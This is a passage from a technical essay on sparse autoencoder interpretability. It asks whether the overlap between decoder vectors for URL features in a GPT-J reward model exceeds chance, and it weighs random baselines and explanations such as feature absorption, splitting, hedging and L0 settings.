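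For unit vectors, with variances measured around zero, the participation ratio also equals 1 divided by the average squared cosine between two independently drawn vectors. Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so their participation ratio is d. For any other set, the ratio gives the effective dimension, which is the number of dimensions in which random vectors would have the same average squared cosine.

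A commenter measured this spread for another model's SAE, which was trained on activations inside an MLP layer with about 2,000 dimensions. For features active on more than one token in 10,000, the cosines between decoder vectors had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002, four times the 0.0005 that random directions would give. The effective dimension is therefore about 500, a quarter of the nominal one. The SAE's developer also expected features to be nearly perpendicular, but guessed that the numbers were too small to mean much. A typical cosine is only 0.045, compared with 0.022 for random directions, but this doubling also doubles the cosine that chance predicts between nearest neighbours.

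Here is the same chance calculation for Riggs's pair at several effective dimensions:

| Effective dimension | Standard deviation of cosines | Fifth-highest of 32,767 by chance | Position of 0.1428, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.057 | 9.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.0221 | 0.080 | 6.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.0313 | 0.113 | 4.6 |
| 650 | 0.0392 | 0.142 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 0.0447 | 0.162 | 3.2 |

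Below an effective dimension of about 650, a fifth-highest cosine of 0.1428 is no more than chance would give.

We can't tell from the other SAE which row applies to GPT-J. If GPT-J's features also use a quarter of the available dimensions, the third row applies and 0.1428 is still 26% above chance. If they use about 500 dimensions whatever the size of the model, 0.1428 is below chance. The Gemma result suggests a milder effect. Extending its steepest power law to all 2,304 dimensions gives an effective dimension of about 1,200, or roughly half, although *The Geometry of Concepts* fitted the law to only the 100 widest axes. The MLP measurement may also be a poor guide, because an MLP's nonlinear step gives individual entries a special status they lack in the activations Riggs studied. Anyone with the released decoder weights could compute the effective dimension for the GPT-J SAEs directly,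 but nobody seems to have published it.

Even that number would need care, because a few very similar pairs can greatly increase the variance. In the MLP example, suppose 99% of pairs had the spread of random vectors in 2,000 dimensions and the other 1% had typical cosines of 0.39. The overall variance would again be 0.002 and the effective dimension 500, although most directions would be as spread out as random ones. The clusters would then have raised the baseline used to detect them. Using the dictionary's own spread as the baseline therefore tests whether a pair is close compared with other pairs in the dictionary, not whether the dictionary as a whole overlaps more than random directions.

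The dictionary as a whole is almost bound to overlap more than chance predicts. A set of 32,768 directions cannot be mutually perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, and its participation ratio cannot exceed 4,096, so the root-mean-square cosine between different features must be at least 0.0146. Random directions give 0.0156, so the average overlap can't be much less than chance. Any structure that concentrates features in some directions more than others increases the overlap.

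### What the rank shows

Riggs's pair of repetition features offers a better test than the size of their cosine, because Riggs did not choose feature 18119 for its direction. If the two features were no more related than any other pair, feature 18119 would be equally likely to have any of the 32,767 ranks by cosine with the other feature, and its chance of being in the top five would be about 1 in 6,600. This calculation needs no assumption about the effective dimension, because crowding raises the cosines of the other features too.

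Riggs may have checked several features before reporting this one. But even if Riggs had checked all 300 shortlisted features and reported the closest, the chance of finding at least one in the top five would be only about 4.5%.

A more serious objection is that some features may be close to many others. On average, each feature appears in the top five of five other features. If feature 18119, which is active on punctuation, appeared in the top five of 500 features, its chance of appearing in this feature's top five would be 1.5%, about a hundred times the average. One can check this by using the decoder weights to count the top-five lists that include feature 18119.

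If it is not such a hub, the two repetition features are closer than an arbitrary pair, even if 0.1428 is an ordinary value for a fifth-closest neighbour. But they share both a topic and an effect on the reward, and the rank cannot show which of these makes them close.

### Baselines that resemble real activations

A common way to account for uneven activations is to draw random vectors with the same unevenness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where they tested whether SAEs outperform dictionaries with random parts. They estimated the covariance of a model's activations from 100,000 tokens of web text, drew vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance and scaled each to length one. They used the vectors as starting points for SAE decoders, but the cosines between such vectors would also provide a baseline for overlap.

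The choice of random baseline can change the conclusion. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved a small language model's activations along various directions and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Every type of SAE feature direction they tested had a larger effect than evenly distributed random directions. Compared with random directions that matched the activations' covariance, the effect was larger for some types of SAE and smaller for others, and it also depended on L0. Much of the difference in the first comparison came from using random directions along which real activations rarely vary.

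Lee and Heimersheim built each random direction as the difference between two simulated activations, so that the average activation cancelled out. A shared average also increases the overlap between directions. If half of every vector's squared length lies along that average, all pairs have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the features are otherwise unrelated.

Outlier dimensions can make a covariance-matched baseline useless. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single component held 96% of the variance in one vision model's activations. The participation ratio is then at most 1.08, so nearly all the matched vectors would lie along one line, with cosines close to 1 or −1, and the baseline could not reveal any real overlap. After an intervention on 50 neurons, the component's share fell to 4%.

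*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in language models, removing one to five dominant dimensions completely changed which pairs of tokens had similar activations. Riggs found features in GPT-J that reflect outlier dimensions, so a baseline for that model should be computed both with and without the dominant components.

A covariance-matched baseline also leaves out the effect of SAE training. One way to include it is to train an SAE on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe the features. These descriptions often predicted where a feature was active about as well as descriptions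 of features from trained networks did.

In the random networks, however, features tended to respond to one token or a handful, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as they did in trained networks. This makes random networks an especially relevant control for URL features, several of which respond to fixed strings such as "://". If an SAE trained on a randomised GPT-J also had a set of overlapping URL features, such overlap would not require anything the model had learned.

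Heap and colleagues also had a version that kept the trained token embeddings, the network's initial vectors for each token, and randomised everything else. Comparing overlap in the two versions would show how much of it comes from tokens that already have similar embeddings. Their published comparison covers reconstruction and descriptions, but the cosines between feature directions could be computed from the same SAEs.

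Neither control isolates the effect of reward training. Isolating it would require training an SAE on the original GPT-J with the same text and checking whether its URL features overlap with each other as much as the reward model's do. If they do, learning to predict preferences did not increase the overlap.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed fixed at random directions. When drawn evenly from all directions, such vectors overlap exactly as much as chance predicts. For one type of SAE, the frozen version explained 58% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. But for another type, the frozen and fully trained versions both reached an accuracy of 0.70 in a test of how well the single best feature identified a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. An SAE can apparently have features for recognisable concepts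 without their decoder vectors being any closer together than chance predicts. Excess overlap between URL features would therefore come from training, not automatically from having several such features.

### Choosing a measure of overlap

Decoder vectors are the natural choice for questions about reward, but measuring overlap with encoder vectors can give a different result. Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature in Gemma-2-9B had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values were clearly lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

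*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared decoder and encoder vectors by using each to match features from a general SAE to those of an SAE trained on specialised text. Most features with a close match by decoder vector also had one by encoder vector, but a smaller group matched different features depending on which vector was used.

A feature can have a close decoder vector and still almost never be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that training can put a decoder vector in the right place while the feature's encoder output is almost never among the k largest, which are the only ones kept active. A count of overlaps among URL features should therefore exclude rarely active ones, since they have little opportunity to affect the reward.

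The sign of the cosine matters too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that are active on a large share of tokens and come in nearly opposite pairs, with cosines close to −1. Averaging signed cosines can hide this overlap, since one pair at 0.9 and another at −0.9 average to 0, while their absolute values average to 0.9. Absolute values are therefore better for finding features that share an axis, but signed values are better for deciding whether two penalties duplicate each other, because opposite vectors at the last layer have opposite effects on the reward.

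Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, average the absolute cosine over all pairs of directions in a dictionary. For random directions this average is 0.80/√d, or 0.0125 in 4,096 dimensions. In their experiments the average changed with L0 even with the model and training text held fixed, and they use it as a warning sign that L0 is badly set. Two dictionaries with different L0 may therefore differ in average overlap for reasons unrelated to reward.

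A group of URL features would also be undetectable in an average over all pairs. Twenty features with mutual cosines of 0.5 form only 190 of the 537 million pairs, so they would raise the average by less than one part in ten thousand.

Measuring only each feature's nearest neighbour would reveal such a group, but this measure has a different chance baseline. The probability that the highest of M random cosines is below a given value is the probability for one cosine, raised to the power M. The nearest neighbour in a random dictionary therefore gets closer as the dictionary grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the median cosine with the nearest neighbour is 0.064 for 32,768 features and 0.071 for 262,144.

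The chance baseline is higher in smaller spaces. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same 128-dimensional activations. For each feature in a dictionary of 1,024, the post recorded the cosine of its closest match in a dictionary of 8,192. The values formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.3. The lower group was almost indistinguishable from the result for random vectors, so a cosine of 0.3 is little evidence of partial resemblance here. The formula above gives a median of about 0.33 for the closest match among 8,192 random directions in this space.

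Nearest-neighbour scores between two dictionaries also depend on which dictionary's features are matched to the other's. Suppose dictionary A has four URL features, all with a cosine of 0.9 to the only URL feature in dictionary B. B's other three features are unrelated to anything in A, with best matches of 0.06. Matching A's features to B gives an average of 0.9, because all four have a best match of 0.9. Matching B's features to A gives an average of 0.27, because only the URL feature has a close match. The first average suggests that the dictionaries are nearly the same, and the second that they have little in common.

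Comparing the SAEs of GPT-J before and after reward training could produce this asymmetry if one SAE had split URLs into more features than the other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* averages the comparisons in both directions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses one-to-one matching, which allows each feature to be a partner only once. In the example, three of A's URL features would then be matched with unrelated features, and the average would be 0.27 in either direction. One-to-one matching removes the asymmetry, but it also hides that A has four versions of one feature.

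### Overlap among features chosen for their reward

Riggs compared URL features that all lowered the reward and reported that their similarity was above random. Pairs picked at random from the dictionary share neither a topic nor an effect on the reward, so the shared topic alone could explain any difference between the two groups.

Choosing features that have the same effect on the reward can also be enough to raise the cosines between them. Suppose two features at the last layer each have a cosine of −0.3 with the reward direction and are otherwise unrelated. Their shared component contributes (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 to the cosine between them, which is nearly six standard deviations for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If one feature lowered the reward and the other raised it, the contribution would be −0.09. Features that strongly affect the reward at this layer will therefore tend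 to overlap when their effects have the same sign, whatever they respond to.

Alignment with the reward direction noticeably raises the cosine between two features only if both are strongly aligned with it. If we took 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and kept the 300 most aligned with an arbitrary vector, their cosines with it would average only 0.046 in absolute value. This shared component would add just 0.002 to the cosine between two directions whose cosines with the vector have the same sign, or 0.017 at an effective dimension of 500. Alignments in real reward models can be much larger. In Skywork-Reward, Nadaf's directions for agreement and hedging had cosines of 0.340 and 0.245 with the reward direction, which adds 0.083 to the cosine between them.

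This effect is probably weaker at earlier layers, such as those Riggs studied, because two features there can lower the reward through different later layers without their directions overlapping much.

A fair test would compare URL features with other features that respond to parts of a fixed pattern but hardly affect the reward, such as features for parts of a date or file path. These control features should also be active about as often as the URL features, in case common features overlap more than rare ones. If URL features had an average cosine of 0.30 and date features 0.28, a comparison with random pairs would make the whole 0.30 look specific to URL features, but at most 0.02 of it could be related to the reward.

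The 190 pairs among 20 URL features provide less evidence than 190 independent pairs would, because each feature appears in 19 pairs and a single unusual direction can shift all 19 of its cosines. Researchers can account for this by drawing thousands of random groups of 20 control features and counting how often a group's average cosine is at least as high as the URL group's.

No published study appears to have compared overlap with chance, or systematically measured it in any other way, among features selected for their effect on a reward. The closest work is Shi and colleagues' map of safety features, but it gives no cosine similarities between feature directions.

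## Does the overlap come from inefficient dictionary learning?

Riggs explains the overlapping URL features by saying that SAEs find the relevant features but compress them inefficiently. In this account, the reward model represents URLs as one object, and the SAE uses several features to represent it, which overlap because each contains part of that object. If so, a better SAE for the same reward model would have less overlap between its features.

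It is more plausible that features like the URL ones share a common part, which an ideal SAE would represent separately, than that they are near-copies that a single feature could replace. One feature can replace two with little loss only if their cosine is high. The best replacement for two directions of length one lies halfway between them and misses a share (1 − c)/2 of the squared length of each, where c is their cosine. The loss is 5% at a cosine of 0.9, but 32% at 0.36, the value in the made-up example of the "://" and ".com" features, and 43% at 0.1428, the value for Riggs's two repetition features.

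### Objects with more than one dimension

The common object may need more than one direction. Riggs compared the URL features to features for days of the week, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found arranged in a circle. The paper counts a two-dimensional representation as a single feature if no rotation of its axes turns it into two independent quantities, as latitude and longitude might be, or into two parts that are never on together, as breeds of dog might be. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are neither, because each limits the other. If one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

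An SAE cannot store a circle as a single feature. Its feature activations cannot be negative, so it needs at least three decoder vectors to reach every point in a plane. With only three, almost every point would need two active features, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If the circle represents the days of the week, seven decoder vectors, one for each day, let the SAE represent any day with a single active feature. Engels and colleagues therefore expected an SAE to cover such a circle with many features whose directions are close together.

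Engels and colleagues turned this into a search method. They grouped decoder vectors by cosine similarity. The simplest version links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. They then reconstructed activations using only one cluster's features and looked at the resulting points in two dimensions. In GPT-2-small, the points for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century formed circles, each in the right order. In the larger Mistral 7B, days and months formed circles. They also automatically scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters for how hard they were to break into simpler parts, and days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They could interpret few other clusters and did not know whether the method had missed objects or few existed, so we cannot assume that URLs form one.

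The cosines in such a cluster follow from the geometry. Seven evenly spaced directions are 360/7, or 51.4, degrees apart. The last column of this table adds a component common to all seven, with half of each vector's squared length:

| Steps apart | Example | Angle | Cosine on a flat circle | Cosine with the common component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday and Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Monday and Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.39 |
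| 3 | Monday and Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.05 |

The last column may be closer to real clusters, because Engels and colleagues found that the points usually form a cone, with an extra direction for intensity. On the flat circle, the average absolute cosine is 0.58, even though the SAE may have covered this two-dimensional object as sparsely as possible. Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions but end up in the same cluster because a chain of close neighbours connects them.

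To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49, Llama 3 8B solved 29 and GPT-2 only 8, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day.

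They repeated the test using the plane found from the SAE cluster at layer 8 of Mistral. The measure was the score of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a more successful intervention. The SAE plane reached −2.01 at layer 8, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, the SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect (0.03). So overlapping features can jointly identify an object that the model uses, even if no single feature does.

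### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Features can also overlap when the underlying directions are perpendicular and one-dimensional. Suppose every URL token adds a direction p for "part of a URL" and one of three directions s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the specific piece, where all four directions are perpendicular and have length one. One possible dictionary has four features, p, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Two features are active at each URL token, with a total strength of 2. Another dictionary has three features, which point along p + s₁, p + s₂ and p + s₃. One is active at each URL token, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty and a lower L0, and each pair of its features has a cosine of 0.5.

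This is a form of feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. If the specific part is k times as long as the common part, the cosine is 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.8 when the specific part is half as long and 0.2 when it is twice as long.

The split dictionary is both smaller and sparser here, so "inefficient" is an odd description of it. It becomes inefficient if the specific directions recur elsewhere. If URLs, file paths and dates all used the same three specific directions, a fully split dictionary would need nine features, while one with separate common and specific parts would need six. Even then, the split dictionary would have only one feature active at a time, so its sparsity penalty would still be lower.

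In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B that has one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because both features are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful.

They were more concerned about absorption, which can happen whenever one concept implies another. They trained a small SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were on independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then allowed feature 1 to be on only when feature 0 was. The SAE's unit for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was on, and the decoder vector for feature 1 became the sum of both directions. With both features on, the SAE reconstructed the input as well as before, using one active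 unit instead of two. The two decoder vectors have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, although the true directions are perpendicular.

If the reward model had a general URL direction and several specific ones, absorption would give the general feature a cosine of 0.71 with each specific feature that had absorbed it, and those specific features would have cosines of 0.5 with each other. Splitting without absorption would also produce cosines of 0.5 between the specific features, but there would be no general feature between them.

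Real cosines can be much smaller even when the absorption is just as important. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was on for most words starting with "s" but off for "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was on about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector before ablating the feature.

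Riggs's cosine of 0.1428 for the repetition features is in the same range, so the part that two features share can matter to the reward even when their cosine is low. Absorption would also help explain why ablating a single URL feature did not close the reward gap, since a general URL feature could be off on exactly the tokens where specific features lowered the reward.

Hedging, the opposite problem, occurs when an SAE has too few features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-unit SAEs on data with two perpendicular features. Feature f₁ was on in 25% of samples, and f₂ was on only in a fifth of those samples. The ideal unit would represent f₁ alone, but the trained unit also contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁.

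The reconstruction loss explains this. If an SAE has no biases, uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and represents only f₁, it misses f₂ when both are on, which happens in 5% of samples. The average squared error is then 0.050. Adding 0.236 of f₂ to the direction makes the error slightly worse when f₁ is alone but much better when both are on, so the average falls to its minimum of 0.038. This 0.236 is close to the quarter they observed. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because the unit is on equally often either way. If two features tend not to occur together, the unit acquires a negative component of the missing one.

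Hedging usually produces weak overlap spread over many features. Two perpendicular features that each include 0.24 of the same missing direction have a cosine of only about 0.05, but if they shared ten missing directions in the same proportion, their cosine would be 0.37. URL features could plausibly share many missing directions, since they occur on the same kinds of web page.

| Mechanism | Decoder vectors in the example | Cosines | Effect of a larger dictionary |
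|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Seven directions in a plane | 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 | Closer neighbours, if the object is continuous |
| Splitting | p + s₁, p + s₂, p + s₃ | 0.50 for every pair | More splitting |
| Absorption | p, p + s₁, p + s₂ | 0.71 with the general feature, 0.50 between specific ones | More absorption |
| Hedging | f₁ + 0.24m, f₂ + 0.24m, where m has no feature | About 0.05 | Less hedging |

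Cosines between decoder vectors won't always distinguish these cases, because they can take almost any value when the lengths are unequal. The encoder vectors provide further evidence. According to Chanin and colleagues, hedging mixes the same component into a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, whereas absorption leaves the general feature's decoder vector unchanged but adds a negative component of the specific feature to its encoder vector. This switches the general feature off when the specific one is present.

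### Setting L0 too low or too high

An SAE with enough units can still mix features if too few units are allowed to be on at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each on 40% of the time, so two were on in an average sample. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The units for the other four features each acquired a positive component of f₀ but no component of one another. When they made the correlations negative, the f₀ components became negative too.

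The training objective rewards this mixing. In a larger version with 50 features, an average of 11 were on at once. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right decoder vectors and the same L0. A researcher who compared their reconstruction errors would therefore choose the SAE with the wrong decoder vectors.

Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features, though many units were still correct, while setting it too low affected every unit. The average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was lowest when L0 was 11, the true value. Mixing raises this average because units that contain pieces of the same features are no longer perpendicular. SAEs that started with too high an L0 and gradually moved to 11 recovered the right features, but those that started too low still had many wrong features at the end of training.

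In language models, nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the cosines with a separate test of quality. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using a range of L0 values, and measured how well small groups of features classified text in more than 100 tasks. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classification was best just above that point. At higher L0 values, the average cosine for the Llama SAEs had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range, so for that layer the cosines could rule out a low L0 but not identify the best one.

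They also found that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even those for large models. If the GPT-J SAEs are typical, a low L0 may cause some of the overlap between URL features. It may account for little of it, however, because these experiments measured the average over all pairs, which URL pairs hardly affect.

### Dictionary size, nested dictionaries and seeds

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE, then training it and an unextended copy further on the same text. If the old decoder vectors contained parts of the new features, they should lose those parts once the new features are added. Compared with the copy, the extended SAE showed this shift at every size they tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and by more than random directions would give. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer.

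In one of their examples, which is close to URLs, they added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and it learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component along the new direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mostly in such links. Before the addition, the SAE had stored part of the concept of style sheet links in the decoder vector of the related "rel" feature.

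A wider SAE reduces hedging but increases splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to avoid this trade-off by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In one of Chanin and colleagues' experiments, the SAE had to reconstruct the activation from its first 128 features alone, and also from its first 512, 2,048, 8,192 and all 32,768. If a general feature among the first 128 failed to fire because a more specific feature outside them covered the same input, the 128-feature reconstruction would get worse. This reduces absorption. But the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge more.

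Absorption adds negative components of the specific features to the general feature's encoder vector, while hedging adds positive ones. To balance these errors, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the errors almost cancel. For SAEs trained on Gemma, they multiplied the weight by a constant for each successively smaller dictionary. A constant of about 0.75 gave better results than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures, including feature splitting, and still did well on absorption. Higher constants gave better results on another measure, the removal of spurious concepts, and they could not fully explain why. They don't expect one setting to be right for all features.

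Features in wider SAEs also miss more of the relevant text on average. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B grew from 65,000 to a million features. But in the widest SAE, the correlation between a feature's sensitivity and its highest decoder cosine similarity with another feature was only 0.06. One might expect features with a very close neighbour to be less sensitive if overlap were a sign of badly divided concepts.

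This is weak evidence against poor training as the cause of the overlap, for two reasons. Tian and colleagues excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled, including rarely active ones. A split feature can also be perfectly sensitive to its own narrow pattern. For example, a feature for "://" would score well if the generated passages contained "://", even if the model treated all parts of a URL alike.

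Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may also divide the same object differently. A continuous circle has no preferred starting point, so one SAE might place seven features at 0, 51.4 and 102.9 degrees and so on, and another might place them halfway between and do equally well. Each feature's closest match in the other dictionary would then have a cosine of 0.90, even though the two groups span the same plane. A researcher who matched features one by one might conclude that the SAEs had found different objects, when they had only divided the same circle differently. If the object consisted of seven separate points instead, training would favor putting a feature on each point, whatever the seed.

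### Close directions with no effect

Before we count several features for one object, we should check that they are all in use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a study by a single independent researcher, tested this in a toy model that stored 22 features well in eight dimensions. The study matched a feature to an SAE unit if the unit's decoder vector had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it, then ablated each matched unit to see whether the model's output changed. In a well-trained SAE, ablating 2 of the 22 matched units had no effect, because those units were never on when their features were present. In a deliberately poor SAE, ablating 17 of 22 had no effect, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1.

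Some of the failures come from features stored in opposite directions. The absolute cosine ignores sign, so one decoder vector can match both features in an opposite pair, although its unit activates for only one of them. Ablating the unit therefore had no effect on the other feature, but adding or subtracting the decoder vector still changed the output for that feature. Competing units crowded out other inert matches in the poor SAE.

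The study looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2-small and matched seven, one of which was inert. Seven matches are too few to reliably estimate how often matches are inert. A handful of decoder vectors were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is more relevant to overlap. Feature 18119, from Riggs's repetition pair, might have a decoder vector of this kind.

Riggs's method partly avoids these problems because it selects features by their estimated effect on the reward, which excludes a URL feature that never activates. But someone who starts from one URL feature and collects its neighbours by cosine similarity could easily include unused copies and hubs, and so overestimate how many features the SAE uses for URLs.

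### When separate features are right

The weekday circle is a less clear case of a single object than it seemed in 2024. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the model treats the circle as continuous, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude instead, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

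The researchers moved the weekday token's activation around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers and the output changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between. The time-of-day shifts did appear, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

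Activations from ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. At first, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removed whatever the context added to all of them. The scatter fell by about two thirds, leaving seven clusters. They acknowledge that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. They also note that part of the step pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, and that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

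If the model has seven states, seven features are a reasonable description, and their cosines of 0.62 result from how the model arranges those states. The same is probably true of URLs. There is nothing intermediate between "://" and ".com", and a language model has to distinguish them to predict what comes next. The reward model started out as a language model, so its activations probably still contain the distinction. An SAE has to reconstruct those activations, whether or not the distinction affects the reward. A dictionary with only one URL feature would therefore lose information, contrary to Riggs's view that an ideal SAE would not separate them.

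The model could still have several URL features and only one URL penalty. The experiment on "short" suggests that one could test this by removing the average direction of the URL features from each decoder vector and ablating only what remains. If this hardly changed the reward, while ablating the complete features raised it, the penalty would depend on the part the features have in common. If ablating what remains still raised the reward by almost as much, the model would be penalising the specific parts separately.

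Forcing features apart would not show whether the overlap comes from inefficient dictionary learning, because it distorts directions that really do overlap. Suppose the model's "://" and ".com" directions have a cosine of 0.36, but the SAE must keep its decoder vectors perpendicular. In the closest perpendicular pair, each vector is about 10.5 degrees from the true direction. To reconstruct a token with "://" at strength 1 and no ".com", the SAE has to set its "://" feature to 0.98 and its ".com" feature to 0.18, so the overlap moves from the decoder vectors to the feature strengths. If the SAE leaves the ".com" feature off, its reconstruction misses about 3% of the squared length.

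This also changes each feature's share of the reward. Suppose both true directions lower the reward by 0.6 per unit through the part they share. The perpendicular "://" feature then accounts for 0.51 of the penalty on this token and the ".com" feature for 0.09, so an explanation based on that dictionary would attribute 16% of the penalty to a ".com" that isn't there. The constraint is even more severe for directions on a circle, since at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other.

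### Predictions for the URL features

If dictionary learning causes the overlap, training new SAEs on the same GPT-J activations should change it. Brinkmann's six SAEs each come from a different layer, so a difference in overlap between them could come from either the layer or the dictionary. A test would need SAEs trained on one layer with different L0s, numbers of features and seeds, and everything else fixed.

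| Change | Prediction if the SAE causes the overlap | Prediction if the model's own directions overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Raise L0 from too low a value | URL cosines fall until L0 is about right, then may rise | URL cosines settle at a value well above zero |
| Enlarge the dictionary | More and closer URL features with splitting, weaker overlap with hedging | The number of URL features levels off and their cosines stay similar |
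| Change the seed | Different URL directions that span a similar space | The same URL directions each time |

The prediction for L0 is the most specific. In the five-feature toy model, the four units overlapped only because each contained some of f₀, and the overlap disappeared at the right L0. If the typical cosine between URL features fell from 0.4 at an L0 of 50 to 0.1 at an L0 of 200, most of the overlap at 50 would be due to the L0 setting. Because L0 affects the whole dictionary, this drop should also be compared with the drop for similar groups, such as features for parts of a date.

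A larger dictionary can raise or lower the cosines between URL features, so the number of these features matters as much as their overlap. If features are evenly spaced around a continuous circle, doubling their number from 7 to 14 raises the cosine between neighbours from 0.62 to 0.90, and doubling it again raises the cosine to 0.97. If they represent a fixed set of strings, a larger dictionary would add few new ones once "://", ".com" and the other common pieces each had a feature. If the overlap came from hedging, a larger dictionary would give the missing directions their own features and the URL cosines would fall.

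A comparison of dictionaries trained with different seeds should cover the spaces that the URL features span as well as their individual directions, since two dictionaries can split the same object into different features. Features for unrelated concepts would provide a baseline for how much directions vary between seeds.

If the cosine similarities between URL features stayed the same in all these tests, that would rule out most accidents of a particular SAE, but not absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity was unlikely to remove it. The same sparsity pressure could therefore produce the same overlap in every test. Absorption would show up as a general URL feature that is active throughout most URLs but inactive on exactly those tokens where a more specific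 URL feature is active.

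## Does the overlap come from the training data?

Three datasets shaped the URL features that Riggs found. EleutherAI trained GPT-J to predict text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. The reward model's developers then trained GPT-J on the HH preference pairs. Brinkmann trained the SAEs on OpenWebText and HH.

Each dataset could cause overlap in a different way. In the pretraining text, the pieces of a URL occur together, so the model could store them in similar directions. In the preference pairs, URLs occur mostly in rejected responses, so training could push every URL feature towards lower reward. The SAE's training text could affect how many SAE features represent URLs, though training an SAE doesn't change the reward model.

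### Pretraining text

In the toy models used to introduce superposition, unrelated features overlapped because they had to share a small space, and the overlap only did harm. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap can help when features tend to occur together.

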